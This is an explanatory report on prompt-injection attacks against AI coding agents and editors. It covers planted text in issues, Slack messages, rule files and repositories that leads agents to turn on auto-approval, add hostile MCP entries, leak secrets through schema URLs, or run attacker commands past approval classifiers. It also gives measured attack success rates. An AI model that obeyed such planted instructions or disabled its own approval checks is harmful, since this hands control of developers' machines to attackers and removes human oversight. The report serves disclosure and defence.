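In *Oasis Security Identifies Security Weakness in Cursor AI Coding Tool* (2025), Oasis researcher Erez Schwartz said that Cursor, unlike other coding tools based on VS Code, turned Workspace Trust off. Public information about its competitors mostly supports this. Mindgard found that Antigravity asks users whether they trust a workspace. Kiro, Amazon's fork of VS Code, also asks. AWS notes in *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) that an attacker could exploit one flaw only if the user trusted the workspace when prompted. Kiro's *Privacy and security* page suggests that users consider workspace trust features but doesn't give the default. For Windsurf, another AI editor built from VS Code, the only evidence is Schwartz's general remark, since the index of Windsurf's documentation lists no page on the subject.

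Kiro's vulnerabilities also show that a prompt protects users only if the code behind it works. In March 2026, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) disclosed that versions before 0.8.0 did not enforce the trust boundary properly, so a malicious project could run code when someone opened it. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) described an attack in which planted instructions could get Kiro's own agent to write a hostile task file, so the project did not need to include one. Amazon fixed this in version 0.11, and Kiro now asks for approval before its agent changes anything in the `.vscode` folder.

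## 2025: Planted text makes agents rewrite the editor's settings

Before agents, a hostile command usually had to be in the project's files when they reached the developer. In the summer of 2025, several researchers showed that a developer could open a clean project and trust it for good reasons, and the agent could then read an outsider's text during the session and write a hostile command into a configuration file. They found this in editors other than Kiro, whose task-file flaw allowed the same kind of attack until Amazon fixed it in 2026.

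Makers of coding agents decided which actions needed approval by how risky they looked. A shell command can do lasting damage, so the user normally sees an approval prompt before it runs. Editing a project file seemed harmless because the developer can read the change and undo it, and an agent that asked before every edit would be tedious to use. Many products therefore let agents edit files in the workspace without asking. But some of those files control the editor, including which commands it runs. An agent that can add the greeting task to `.vscode/tasks.json` can get the command run without approval if the editor allows automatic tasks.

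Reviewing the edit afterwards can be too late. When Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, changes a file in VS Code, the user sees two buttons, "keep" and "undo". According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, the agent has already changed the file on disk by then, so "keep" does nothing. Microsoft designed it this way because the agent works through several files step by step. But VS Code reloads some configuration files whenever they change, so a command can run before the user responds, and "undo" restores the file without reversing what the command did.

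A security researcher at GitHub tested this with an issue, which is an entry in a repository's list of bugs and requests. Strangers can usually open one on a public repository. The issue contained instructions for the agent to edit the user's own VS Code settings, outside the project, and replace the command that started an MCP server with one that opened the calculator. When the researcher asked Copilot about the issue, the agent edited the settings, VS Code reloaded the server, and the calculator opened before the researcher could review the change.

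### Copilot and the setting that removes approval prompts

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a related flaw (CVE-2025-53773) to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. A VS Code setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, let the agent use every tool without an approval prompt. The setting was labelled experimental but included in the ordinary release, and a project could turn it on in `.vscode/settings.json`.

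The attack worked only if a developer was using Copilot's agent mode, the agent read text planted by an outsider, and the model followed that text, which models do only some of the time. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger put the text in a source file because that was easiest to test, but a web page or a reply from an MCP server would also have worked.

The attack begins when the developer asks Copilot about the source file. The planted text leads the agent to turn on `chat.tools.autoApprove` in the project's settings, creating the settings file if it doesn't exist. VS Code shows no prompt, because this is an ordinary edit inside the workspace, and applies the new setting at once. The agent then asks to run `echo Hello from this project`. Normally the developer would have to approve that command, but the approval prompts are now off, so it runs and prints the greeting in the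 terminal.

Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator on Windows and macOS. Once the setting was on, the agent could also browse the web and run further commands without asking. Rehberger warned that malicious code started this way could copy the planted text into the developer's other projects and commit it, which would pass the attack to colleagues. A version with the instructions in invisible characters worked several times but was less reliable. Models often refused it, and VS Code usually marks such characters for the user.

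Microsoft reproduced the attack, told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix with its August security updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk had found the flaw independently. The flaw also affected Visual Studio 2022, a Microsoft development program separate from VS Code. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as 17.14.0 up to 17.14.12, which contains the fix.

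In September Microsoft also renamed the setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, as it explained in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). It had noticed people turning on full automatic approval without thinking enough about the consequences, some because they wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft did not carry over anyone's old choice, so people who wanted full automatic approval had to turn it on again, and they saw a warning the first time it was about to take effect. The new name should also have disabled any line that an attacker had planted under the old one.

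### Cursor and the MCP server that nobody approved

Cursor reads its list of MCP servers from a file called `mcp.json`. An entry gives a name, a program to start and the program's arguments:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "greeter": {
      "command": "echo",
      "args": ["Hello from this project"]
    }
  }
}
```

Because `echo` is not an MCP server, Cursor would fail to connect to it, but only after running the command.

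*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) described how Cursor started any new entry in the user's own copy of this file, `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, as soon as the entry appeared. Abu's team at Aim Labs, a security company's research group, called the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

The attack worked on users who had connected an MCP server that fetches other people's text. Abu used one for Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker posts a message in a public channel, and the developer later asks Cursor to summarise recent messages. The MCP server returns the attacker's message among them, and its text leads the agent to "improve" `mcp.json` by adding an entry. Cursor displays the edit as a suggestion, but it has already saved the file and started the new entry's command, so rejecting the edit makes no difference. In Abu's test, the command created an empty file in the user's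 home folder.

The hostile text came from a chat channel. A trust prompt would not have helped this developer, because they had opened their own project and used a tool they had set up themselves.

MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) is the official record from the organisation that runs the CVE list, and it describes the same flaw in a file inside the project. Cursor already asked for approval before its agent edited an existing dotfile (a file whose name or folder begins with a dot, as configuration files often do), but not before the agent created a new one. A project where no one had configured MCP, and which therefore had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, was easier to attack than one that already had the file.

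Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day. Abu lists the fixed version as 1.3, while MITRE lists 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer version to check for. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor says that an attacker would have to combine the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This makes prompt injection sound like a second bug that someone could fix. No known model resists it completely, so a vendor should assume that an attacker can already use it.

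### Cursor and the approved server that changed

Cursor asked before starting an MCP server from a project's configuration, but only the first time. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor stored the user's approval under the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed. The flaw, which their company, Check Point, called MCPoison, can be exploited without planted text or a mistake by a model.

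A developer might approve the `greeter` entry above because `echo` is harmless. Someone who can commit to the repository could later replace `echo` with another program while keeping the name `greeter`. Once the developer fetches the change, Cursor runs the new program without asking again. It also runs the program each time the developer opens the project, which gives the attacker lasting access.

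INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as vulnerable. It says the attacker must be able either to write to a branch (a line of development in the repository) that the user works on, or to change files already on the user's machine. An agent following planted text could in principle change those files, although Cursor asked the user to approve edits to existing dotfiles.

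Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the problem, but Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an extra space, made Cursor prompt the user for approval again.

That fixes the swap Check Point demonstrated, but it does not cover changes to the program that the entry starts. If an approved entry runs a script in the project, a later commit can change the script without changing `mcp.json`. An entry that names a package without pinning its version has the same weakness.

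### IDEsaster: ordinary editor features as weapons

In December 2025 Marzouk published the results of about six months of testing under the name IDEsaster. IDE stands for integrated development environment, an editor with built-in tools for compiling, running and debugging code. The Hacker News reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE identifiers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, JetBrains' agent Junie, and the VS Code add-on agents Roo Code and Cline. Marzouk told the site that several attacks worked on every AI editor in the study.

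Rehberger and Abu had made agents change their own permissions or tools. Marzouk instead looked at features that editors had offered for years before adding agents. In Marzouk's view, the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" when they consider what an attacker might do, and treat old features as safe because they have caused little trouble so far. But a setting that names the PHP interpreter poses a different risk once an agent can change it, because the agent may be following a stranger's instructions.

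Each attack combines planted text, an agent tool that works without approval, and an editor feature that causes the damage. Marzouk's examples fall into three patterns.

**Remote schemas.** Many configuration files, including `tasks.json`, are in JSON. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema to check the file for mistakes. In this attack, the agent reads a file containing a secret, then writes a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and contains the secret. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the secret to the attacker.

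No command runs. The editor makes this request, so an approval prompt for the agent's web requests would not appear. The flaw received CVEs in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie. Copilot and Kiro were also vulnerable but received no CVE. Asking the user before edits to configuration files does little against this attack, because it works with almost any JSON file.

**Overwritten settings.** The agent changes a setting such as `php.validate.executablePath` to point to the attacker's code. Imperva's test project contained this change from the start. Unlike an automatic task, this attack works without the developer reopening the project.

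MITRE published Cursor's version of the pattern in August as CVE-2025-54130, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025). Copilot's falls under CVE-2025-53773, the same identifier as Rehberger's attack. Zed also received a CVE, although it is not a VS Code fork. JetBrains editors keep project settings in a different file, `.idea/workspace.xml`, which can contain the path to Git.

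VS Code can open several folders in one window as a multi-root workspace. A `.code-workspace` file lists the folders and can also contain settings for all of them. An agent that can write to this file can therefore change the editor's settings without editing `.vscode/settings.json`.

Many users have a workspace file they didn't create. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-61590* (2025), VS Code automatically creates an untitled workspace file with the folders and settings from the current session. Cursor had already fixed CVE-2025-54130, but its agent could still change the same settings through the workspace file until version 1.7 prevented this in autumn 2025.

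Microsoft had the same problem. On 27 November 2025, Marzouk announced a way around the August fix in a public post, which Intruder includes on its page about the original flaw, *CVE-2025-53773*. Microsoft labelled the new flaw CVE-2025-64660, and OSV, a database of flaws in open source software, lists VS Code 1.106.2 as the repaired version (*CVE-2025-64660*, 2025).

The total of more than 30 vulnerabilities counts the same feature again for each product that has it, so there were far fewer separate ideas. The total also doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed, because in each case the model has to follow the planted text. The study does establish that the problem was common to the whole design, since companies with different code and different models had all allowed agents to write files that their editors would act on.

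### Asking before the agent edits sensitive files

Microsoft released its first general fix on 11 September 2025, in the same version of VS Code that renamed the automatic approval setting. By default, the agent now needs the user's approval to edit dotfiles, files in common system folders and anything outside the workspace. A few weeks earlier, GitHub had announced that the agent could no longer edit files outside the workspace at all.

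VS Code shows this prompt before the edit. If planted text leads the agent to try to add the greeting task to `.vscode/tasks.json`, the user can refuse, and the file stays as it was. The agent can still edit ordinary source files without approval, so the user sees far fewer prompts than if every edit needed it. Rehberger had argued for the stricter rule, in which a person approves every change before the agent makes it, and noted that many other editors already showed users each change first.

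Users can adjust the list with a setting called `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`, which matches file names against patterns. This example makes VS Code ask before the agent edits scripts in a folder named `tools`:

```json
{
  "chat.tools.edits.autoApprove": {
    "**/tools/*.sh": false
  }
}
```

Other companies have similar lists. According to *Permission modes*, the coding tool from the data company Snowflake asks the user before editing JSON files in `.vscode`, anything in Git's own folder, or `.code-workspace` files. It also asks before editing `package.json`, which can contain commands that run when someone installs a JavaScript project's packages, and `build.rs`, a program that Rust's build tool runs before compiling the rest of the code. If a file matches several patterns, the last one applies, so a user who adds a broad permission at the end can cancel the earlier protections without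 noticing.

GitHub had to repair VS Code's new check within two months. Its advisory *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), published on 11 November, revealed that planted text could still get Copilot to change files such as `.vscode/settings.json` without the confirmation prompt. GitHub fixed this by guarding new files in the same way as changes to existing ones, as Cursor had done in July. GitHub published another advisory under the same title that day, for a flaw that it fixed by validating the file paths that the agent gives to the editing tools. Version 0.32.5 and later of the Copilot Chat extension include both fixes.

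Cursor's check had a different gap. It treated `mcp.json` and `MCP.json` as different names, but Windows and macOS normally treat them as the same file. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* explains that this let planted text lead the agent to change a protected file. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7.

### Why the list of protected files stays incomplete

Deciding which files need protection is much harder than fixing a check that mishandles capital letters, because the answer depends on the extensions and tools each developer has installed.

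Any extension can add a setting that holds the path to a program, as VS Code's PHP extension does. Microsoft can't list all those settings in advance, since new extensions keep appearing. Protecting the whole of `.vscode/settings.json` avoids judging each setting. But VS Code also reads settings from workspace files, and a rule for names beginning with a dot would not cover `project.code-workspace`. An extension may also have its own configuration file, with any name its developer chose.

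A legitimate setting can make another file dangerous. Suppose a team's settings tell an extension to check code with `tools/lint.sh`, a script in the project. The script is not a dotfile, so VS Code's default rules let the agent edit it without asking. If planted text leads the agent to add the greeting command to the script, the extension runs that command at its next check, even though the settings file has not changed. The pattern in the example above would protect the script, but the team has to know that the script matters and add the pattern themselves.

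The list also has to cover other companies' products. Rehberger pointed out that developers often use several agents in the same project, and each keeps its configuration there. One agent could edit another's file to add an MCP server or a command that the other may run without asking. A vendor would have to keep track of its competitors' file formats to prevent this.

Protecting more files also means more prompts. Developers often change `package.json` for ordinary reasons such as adding a package, so a tool that prompts for each change will mostly interrupt legitimate work. A list of every file that might affect what runs would include most of the source code, because developers run the code that agents write for them. The user would then have to approve nearly every edit, and would probably do so without reading it.

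Even a complete list would control only the agent's editing tools. An agent can also change a file by running a command, perhaps one the user has already approved for another purpose. Microsoft warns in Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* that requiring approval for sensitive edits does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass the requirement. Microsoft also says in VS Code's guide to trust and safety that this approval "isn't a filesystem restriction", which means that the operating system does not enforce it.

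### Whose risk is it?

Microsoft and Cursor treated the problems reported in 2025 as flaws in their own products and fixed them. Other companies left more to users' judgment. Anthropic, for example, responded to Marzouk's findings about Claude Code with a security warning, according to The Hacker News.

Amazon acknowledged in an AWS bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025), that planted instructions could make Kiro run code by changing the settings of the editor or its MCP servers. The flaw affected both Kiro's Supervised mode and its more independent Autopilot mode, but the version Amazon released on 1 August asked for confirmation only in Supervised mode. Amazon recommended that customers choose controls to suit their own environment and referred them to its "shared responsibility models". It also stated that an attacker needed access to the local system to plant the instructions.

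The last claim turned out to be wrong. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Cymulate reported Kiro's task-file flaw and showed that the instructions could come from a web page the agent read. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) stressed that a user trusts a folder once, while planted text can reach the agent at any time afterwards. AWS's June advisory described the attackers as remote and unauthenticated, meaning they need neither an account nor access to the machine.

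Cursor was less receptive to a report from the same researchers about its command-line agent. On Windows, planted text could make the agent save a program in the project without asking, and Cursor could later run that program in place of a tool it was looking for. Cursor closed the report after eight days, saying that findings which require a malicious program "lack an attack vector". But the report had described an attack vector, since planted text could make the agent itself save the program. The researchers objected and received no answer. In June 2026 Kalendarov and colleagues wrote that the attack still worked.

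In the online discussion that Visual Studio Magazine reported, Daniel Imms of the VS Code team wrote that at some point "it's really on the user" not to dismiss a large security warning and trust things they don't actually trust. That argument is reasonable when someone opens a stranger's project and clicks through the trust prompt. It doesn't fit the Slack attack on Cursor, where the developer was right to trust the project and had asked only for a summary of their messages.

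Marzouk also advises people to use AI editors only with projects and files they trust, but recognises that even a trustworthy MCP server can deliver an attacker's text, for example from a pull request. Marzouk therefore suggests checking web pages for hidden instructions before giving them to an agent. Few developers will do that regularly, since many use an agent to avoid reading every page themselves. Marzouk has more practical advice for the companies, which is to give each agent tool only the access it needs and to run commands in a sandbox.

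## From September 2025: Do models refuse, and can they approve their own commands?

The attacks that Rehberger, Abu and Marzouk demonstrated in 2025 mostly worked by getting a model to follow planted text. A company deciding which actions need an approval prompt also has to know how often models follow such text. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) was the first paper to measure this systematically for AI code editors.

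The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 by planting their text in rule files. A rule file contains a team's instructions to an agent on how to write code, and many developers download one instead of writing their own. The researchers took five from a popular public collection and matched each with a suitable open source project, such as a Chrome extension or a C++ program.

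The researchers took their attacks from Atomic Red Team, a library of commands that security teams run on their own machines to test whether their monitoring detects attacks. They rewrote the descriptions of these commands in neutral technical language and added them to the rule files one at a time, as if each were a normal step in the work. The 314 planted instructions covered 70 attack techniques. Most described an action, such as creating a user account, and left the agent to work out the command.

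A script opened each project and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. The agent had three minutes. The researchers had turned off all approval prompts, which they say many developers do to save time, so a model that followed the planted text could run shell commands without anyone approving them.

When Cursor chose the model itself, in its Auto setting, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on a single TypeScript project:

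| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant model in Copilot, but it gave way almost twice as often in Cursor. The difference must come largely from the harness, perhaps from the standing instructions it gives the model, so a rate measured in one editor is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

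Success rates also varied by type of action. In Cursor's Auto setting, averaged over the five projects, 91.1% of attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded. The rate was 77.0% for collecting files, 68.2% for obtaining passwords and keys, and 62.7% for changes that would give an attacker lasting access. Sending data to an outside server succeeded 55.6% of the time, though only nine of the planted instructions asked for it. Agents routinely list files and inspect their surroundings, which may be why instructions to do so succeeded so often.

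### What the researchers counted

Agents can write the same command in several ways, so the researchers wrote a program to compare the commands each agent ran with the command expected from the attack. The program treated equivalent tools as the same and allowed for routine steps such as changing folder. A run counted as a success if the agent's commands contained at least a fifth of the expected command's parts, or any matching part that did more than set things up.

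That is a lenient standard, but two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% of them correctly. In 89.6% of the successful attacks, the agent carried out the whole action. Counting only those would reduce Cursor's rate from 83.4% to roughly 75%.

The remaining runs were not all refusals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot, the agent ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of cases. The researchers did not record the agents' reasoning, so they could not tell whether a model had detected the attack, missed the text or run out of time. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor did label one change as sensitive and prompt the user to review the commands first, but this helps only if a user is there to review them.

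In a smaller test with 20 of the attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded whether the developer mentioned the rule file or asked for something unrelated. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, with different versions of the surrounding text producing anywhere from 0 to 19 successes. The success rate therefore depends partly on how well the attacker writes. Liu and colleagues had used fairly plain language, so they expected a determined attacker to do better.

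They also tested whether blocking the terminal would help, by changing the planted text to an instruction to put the command in the project's source code. In 88.2% of 314 tests, the agent wrote code containing what the attacker wanted. A developer who later ran the program would also run the command, with no approval prompt.

### Lower rates in 2026

Newer models resist planted text far better than the models in that study. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that a single attack from this benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did much worse, with rates as high as 92% in the same comparison.

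By July 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Over 15 attempts the rate was 2.0%, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This version of the benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, other tool use and graphical interfaces.

Digital Applied (2026) gives figures for coding alone from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the report on the model's abilities and safety tests that the company published with it. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the text after seeing what fails, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

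OpenAI's figures vary with how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to coding agents, because they read planted text in files and tool results. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes a robustness score of 0.910 out of 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol when the attack arrives through a function call, which models use to run tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the newer model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

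The same model failed between one time in 2,000 and one time in five, depending on the test. None of the 2026 tests repeated the attacks of Liu and colleagues, so the fall from 83.4% to less than 1% compares results from different tests. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did face the same kind of coding test, where the improvement was about fivefold.

Models have also refused real attacks. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for AI agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, though other agents did not.

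### What a rate per attempt means

An attacker who fails can change the text and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% (*p* = 0.002), an attacker has a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, 18% in 100, and 86% in 1,000.

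The formula can overstate the danger because attempts against the same target are not independent. Gray Swan measured 2.0% for Opus 5 over 15 attempts, where the formula gives 3%. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, so once attacks have succeeded in the easy ones, most further attempts are made in situations where attacks nearly always fail.

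An attacker can target many developers at once, though. If 5,000 agents read a poisoned README and the attack works on 0.2% of them, it will succeed ten times on average. The attacker can also test different wordings in private before publishing the attack, because anyone can buy access to the same models. A published rate for a fixed set of attacks does not account for this testing.

### From lists of safe commands to Autopilot

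While models were becoming more resistant, editors were removing the approval prompts that protect users when a model fails. They began with fixed lists of patterns. The harness compares each command the agent proposes with the list and runs it without a prompt if it matches a safe pattern. In September, GitHub (2025) announced a setting that let people and organisations turn this automatic approval on or off for VS Code's terminal, and a better interface for editing the rules.

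Even simple commands are hard to classify. Microsoft's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) added several to the default list, including `git ls-files`, which lists the files that Git tracks, and `rg`, which searches text. The entry for `rg` excludes two options that can make it start another program. The entry for `sed`, which edits text, also has exceptions.

The same release began approving npm scripts automatically. These are named commands in a JavaScript project's `package.json`, typically for building or testing it:

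```json
{
  "scripts": {
    "greet": "node tools/greet.js"
  }
}
```

When the agent asks to run `npm run greet`, VS Code lets it. Nobody could tell from a general list of commands whether that is safe, because each project decides what its scripts do. Microsoft said it approves them anyway because agents work only in folders the user has trusted, and because VS Code protects files such as `package.json` from the agent's edits.

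That argument holds for a project that was safe when the user trusted it and has not changed since. But VS Code doesn't prompt the user again after an update from a colleague's hijacked account. Protecting `package.json` also doesn't stop an agent from changing `tools/greet.js`, the ordinary source file that this command runs. Users who want a prompt can set `chat.tools.terminal.autoApproveWorkspaceNpmScripts` to `false`.

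In early 2026 Microsoft made it easier to skip all approval prompts. GitHub (2026) announced in March that users could type `/yolo` in the chat box to turn on automatic approval for every tool, and suggested combining it with a sandbox. Six months earlier, Microsoft had renamed the setting that this command turns on because people were enabling it without enough thought.

Version 1.111 followed on 9 March with a menu of three permission levels, which Visual Studio Magazine tested in *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). Default Approvals keeps the user's existing rules and prompts. Bypass Approvals removes the prompts. Autopilot, then in preview, also has the agent continue until the task is finished. GitHub (2026) says agents in this mode "approve their own actions".

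Microsoft also tried to make the remaining prompts more useful. GitHub (2026) reported that in May, VS Code began experimentally showing an AI-generated risk level and a short explanation beside terminal commands awaiting approval. The user still decides whether to run the command, but may stop reading it if they trust the label.

On 10 June, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) announced that Autopilot was now "enabled by default". Techzine reported this as a change for all users. Autopilot did become available to all users, but new chats probably don't all start in it, because the release notes describe a separate setting, `chat.permissions.default`, for the permission level of new chats. Organisations can control or hide Autopilot through `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`.

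The release also introduced an optional Advanced Autopilot, in which a small second model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has finished. It does not check whether the next command is safe. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.122*, the terminal sandbox has applied only under Default Approvals since that version, so someone who chooses Autopilot gives up both the prompts and the sandbox.

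### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model, called a classifier, decides whether each action is safe before the harness carries it out. The mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. VS Code's Claude agent had gained it in May, as Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code 1.121 Adds Remote Agents, Built-in HTML and Mermaid Previews* (2026) reported. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review, which judges requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a request to run a shell command with more access than the sandbox allows.

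Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the review applies the user's own permission rules first, except those so broad that they would approve almost anything, such as a rule allowing every Python command. The classifier then looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, Claude normally tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts.

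The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the model reads them.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people review commands badly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but they give a stream of individual commands much less attention. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

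In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one approval prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes mattered less than on a developer's own machine, so some may have been unusually careless. That doesn't explain why they got worse as they saw more prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier is better than a tired human at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that it is better at spotting commands an attacker has disguised.

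For those, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

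Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even without auto mode, so most of Claude's protection in this test came from the model. The lack of successes with auto mode is therefore little evidence of how well the classifier works. A small risk could also remain, since a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in 720 independent attempts about 6% of the time. Many of the attacks involved using a web browser, and Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker trying to get a command past auto mode would develop the attack against auto mode.

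Rehberger did so within weeks, publishing an attack on 26 August. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and that variants succeeded in three and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. They do show that the zero applies to one set of attacks, not to auto mode as a whole.

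In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that a classifier was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with human testers, and asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose instructions present a harmful download as an ordinary step before running the tests.

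### Commands that look harmless when reviewed

Security researchers at Mozilla had demonstrated something close to that in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a repository that the Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, built to test agents such as Claude Code. The repository contained normal-looking setup instructions and no malicious code. When the agent followed the instructions, it hit an error and ran the suggested fix, which fetched a command from the researchers' server and ran it. This gave the researchers a shell with the developer's permissions.

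A person or model that read every file in the repository beforehand would not have found the harmful command, because it wasn't there yet. A classifier that sees only the text of the proposed command would miss it too. 0DIN wants agents to show what a command will execute. This would help when the contents are already on the disk, but contents that come from a server can change between the check and the run. Developers can more easily follow 0DIN's advice to treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

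On 8 July the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, published an attack aimed at more cautious users, who ask an agent to check a third-party library for security problems. In its *Exploit Brief*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov tested Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex in Auto-review with GPT-5.5. Both tools had their standard configuration, without hooks or MCP servers.

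In each case the agent ran the researchers' program on the machine without asking the user. The planted files made the program look like part of the work the user had requested. In some runs Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed something wrong with the files but ran the program anyway. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes.

The attack used no configuration file, so, according to the brief, it didn't depend on the user accepting Claude Code's trust prompt. Khlaaf and Milanov say they repeated it many times, but they give no success rate. Sonnet 5 was also one of the models with no failures in the Trajectory Labs test, which used a slightly later version of Claude Code. Unless that version had fixed the weakness, it was present during the test and none of the 720 attempts triggered it.

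Neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack. Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about it anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reported no reply from either.

Khlaaf and Milanov conclude that no agent should read untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. They don't think approval prompts are an adequate alternative, because people stop reading them. In Infosecurity Magazine, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf agreed that model updates cannot remove the weakness, but disagreed that it undermines the use of AI for defence. Mahammadli blamed a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, protected only by a classifier. Separating those powers would let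 an agent review a hostile library without being able to do much damage. Mahammadli's conclusion seems the better one, though acting on it means giving up the standard configuration that Khlaaf and Milanov tested.

### Agents that nobody is watching

Some agents run with no developer present. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start one on a temporary machine whenever someone opens an issue, for example to label it or look for duplicates. On a public repository, any stranger can often give the agent text to read this way. The machine may hold access tokens, which let the agent post replies or change the code.

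In August 2026 the security company Novee Security reported flaws in three agents used this way. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives the results:

- **Claude Code:** instructions hidden in an issue could run code on the temporary machine, which might expose tokens and let the attacker change the repository. Novee later found a second flaw that allowed data theft.
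- **Gemini CLI:** Google's command-line agent could give an attacker access to sensitive credentials. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale.
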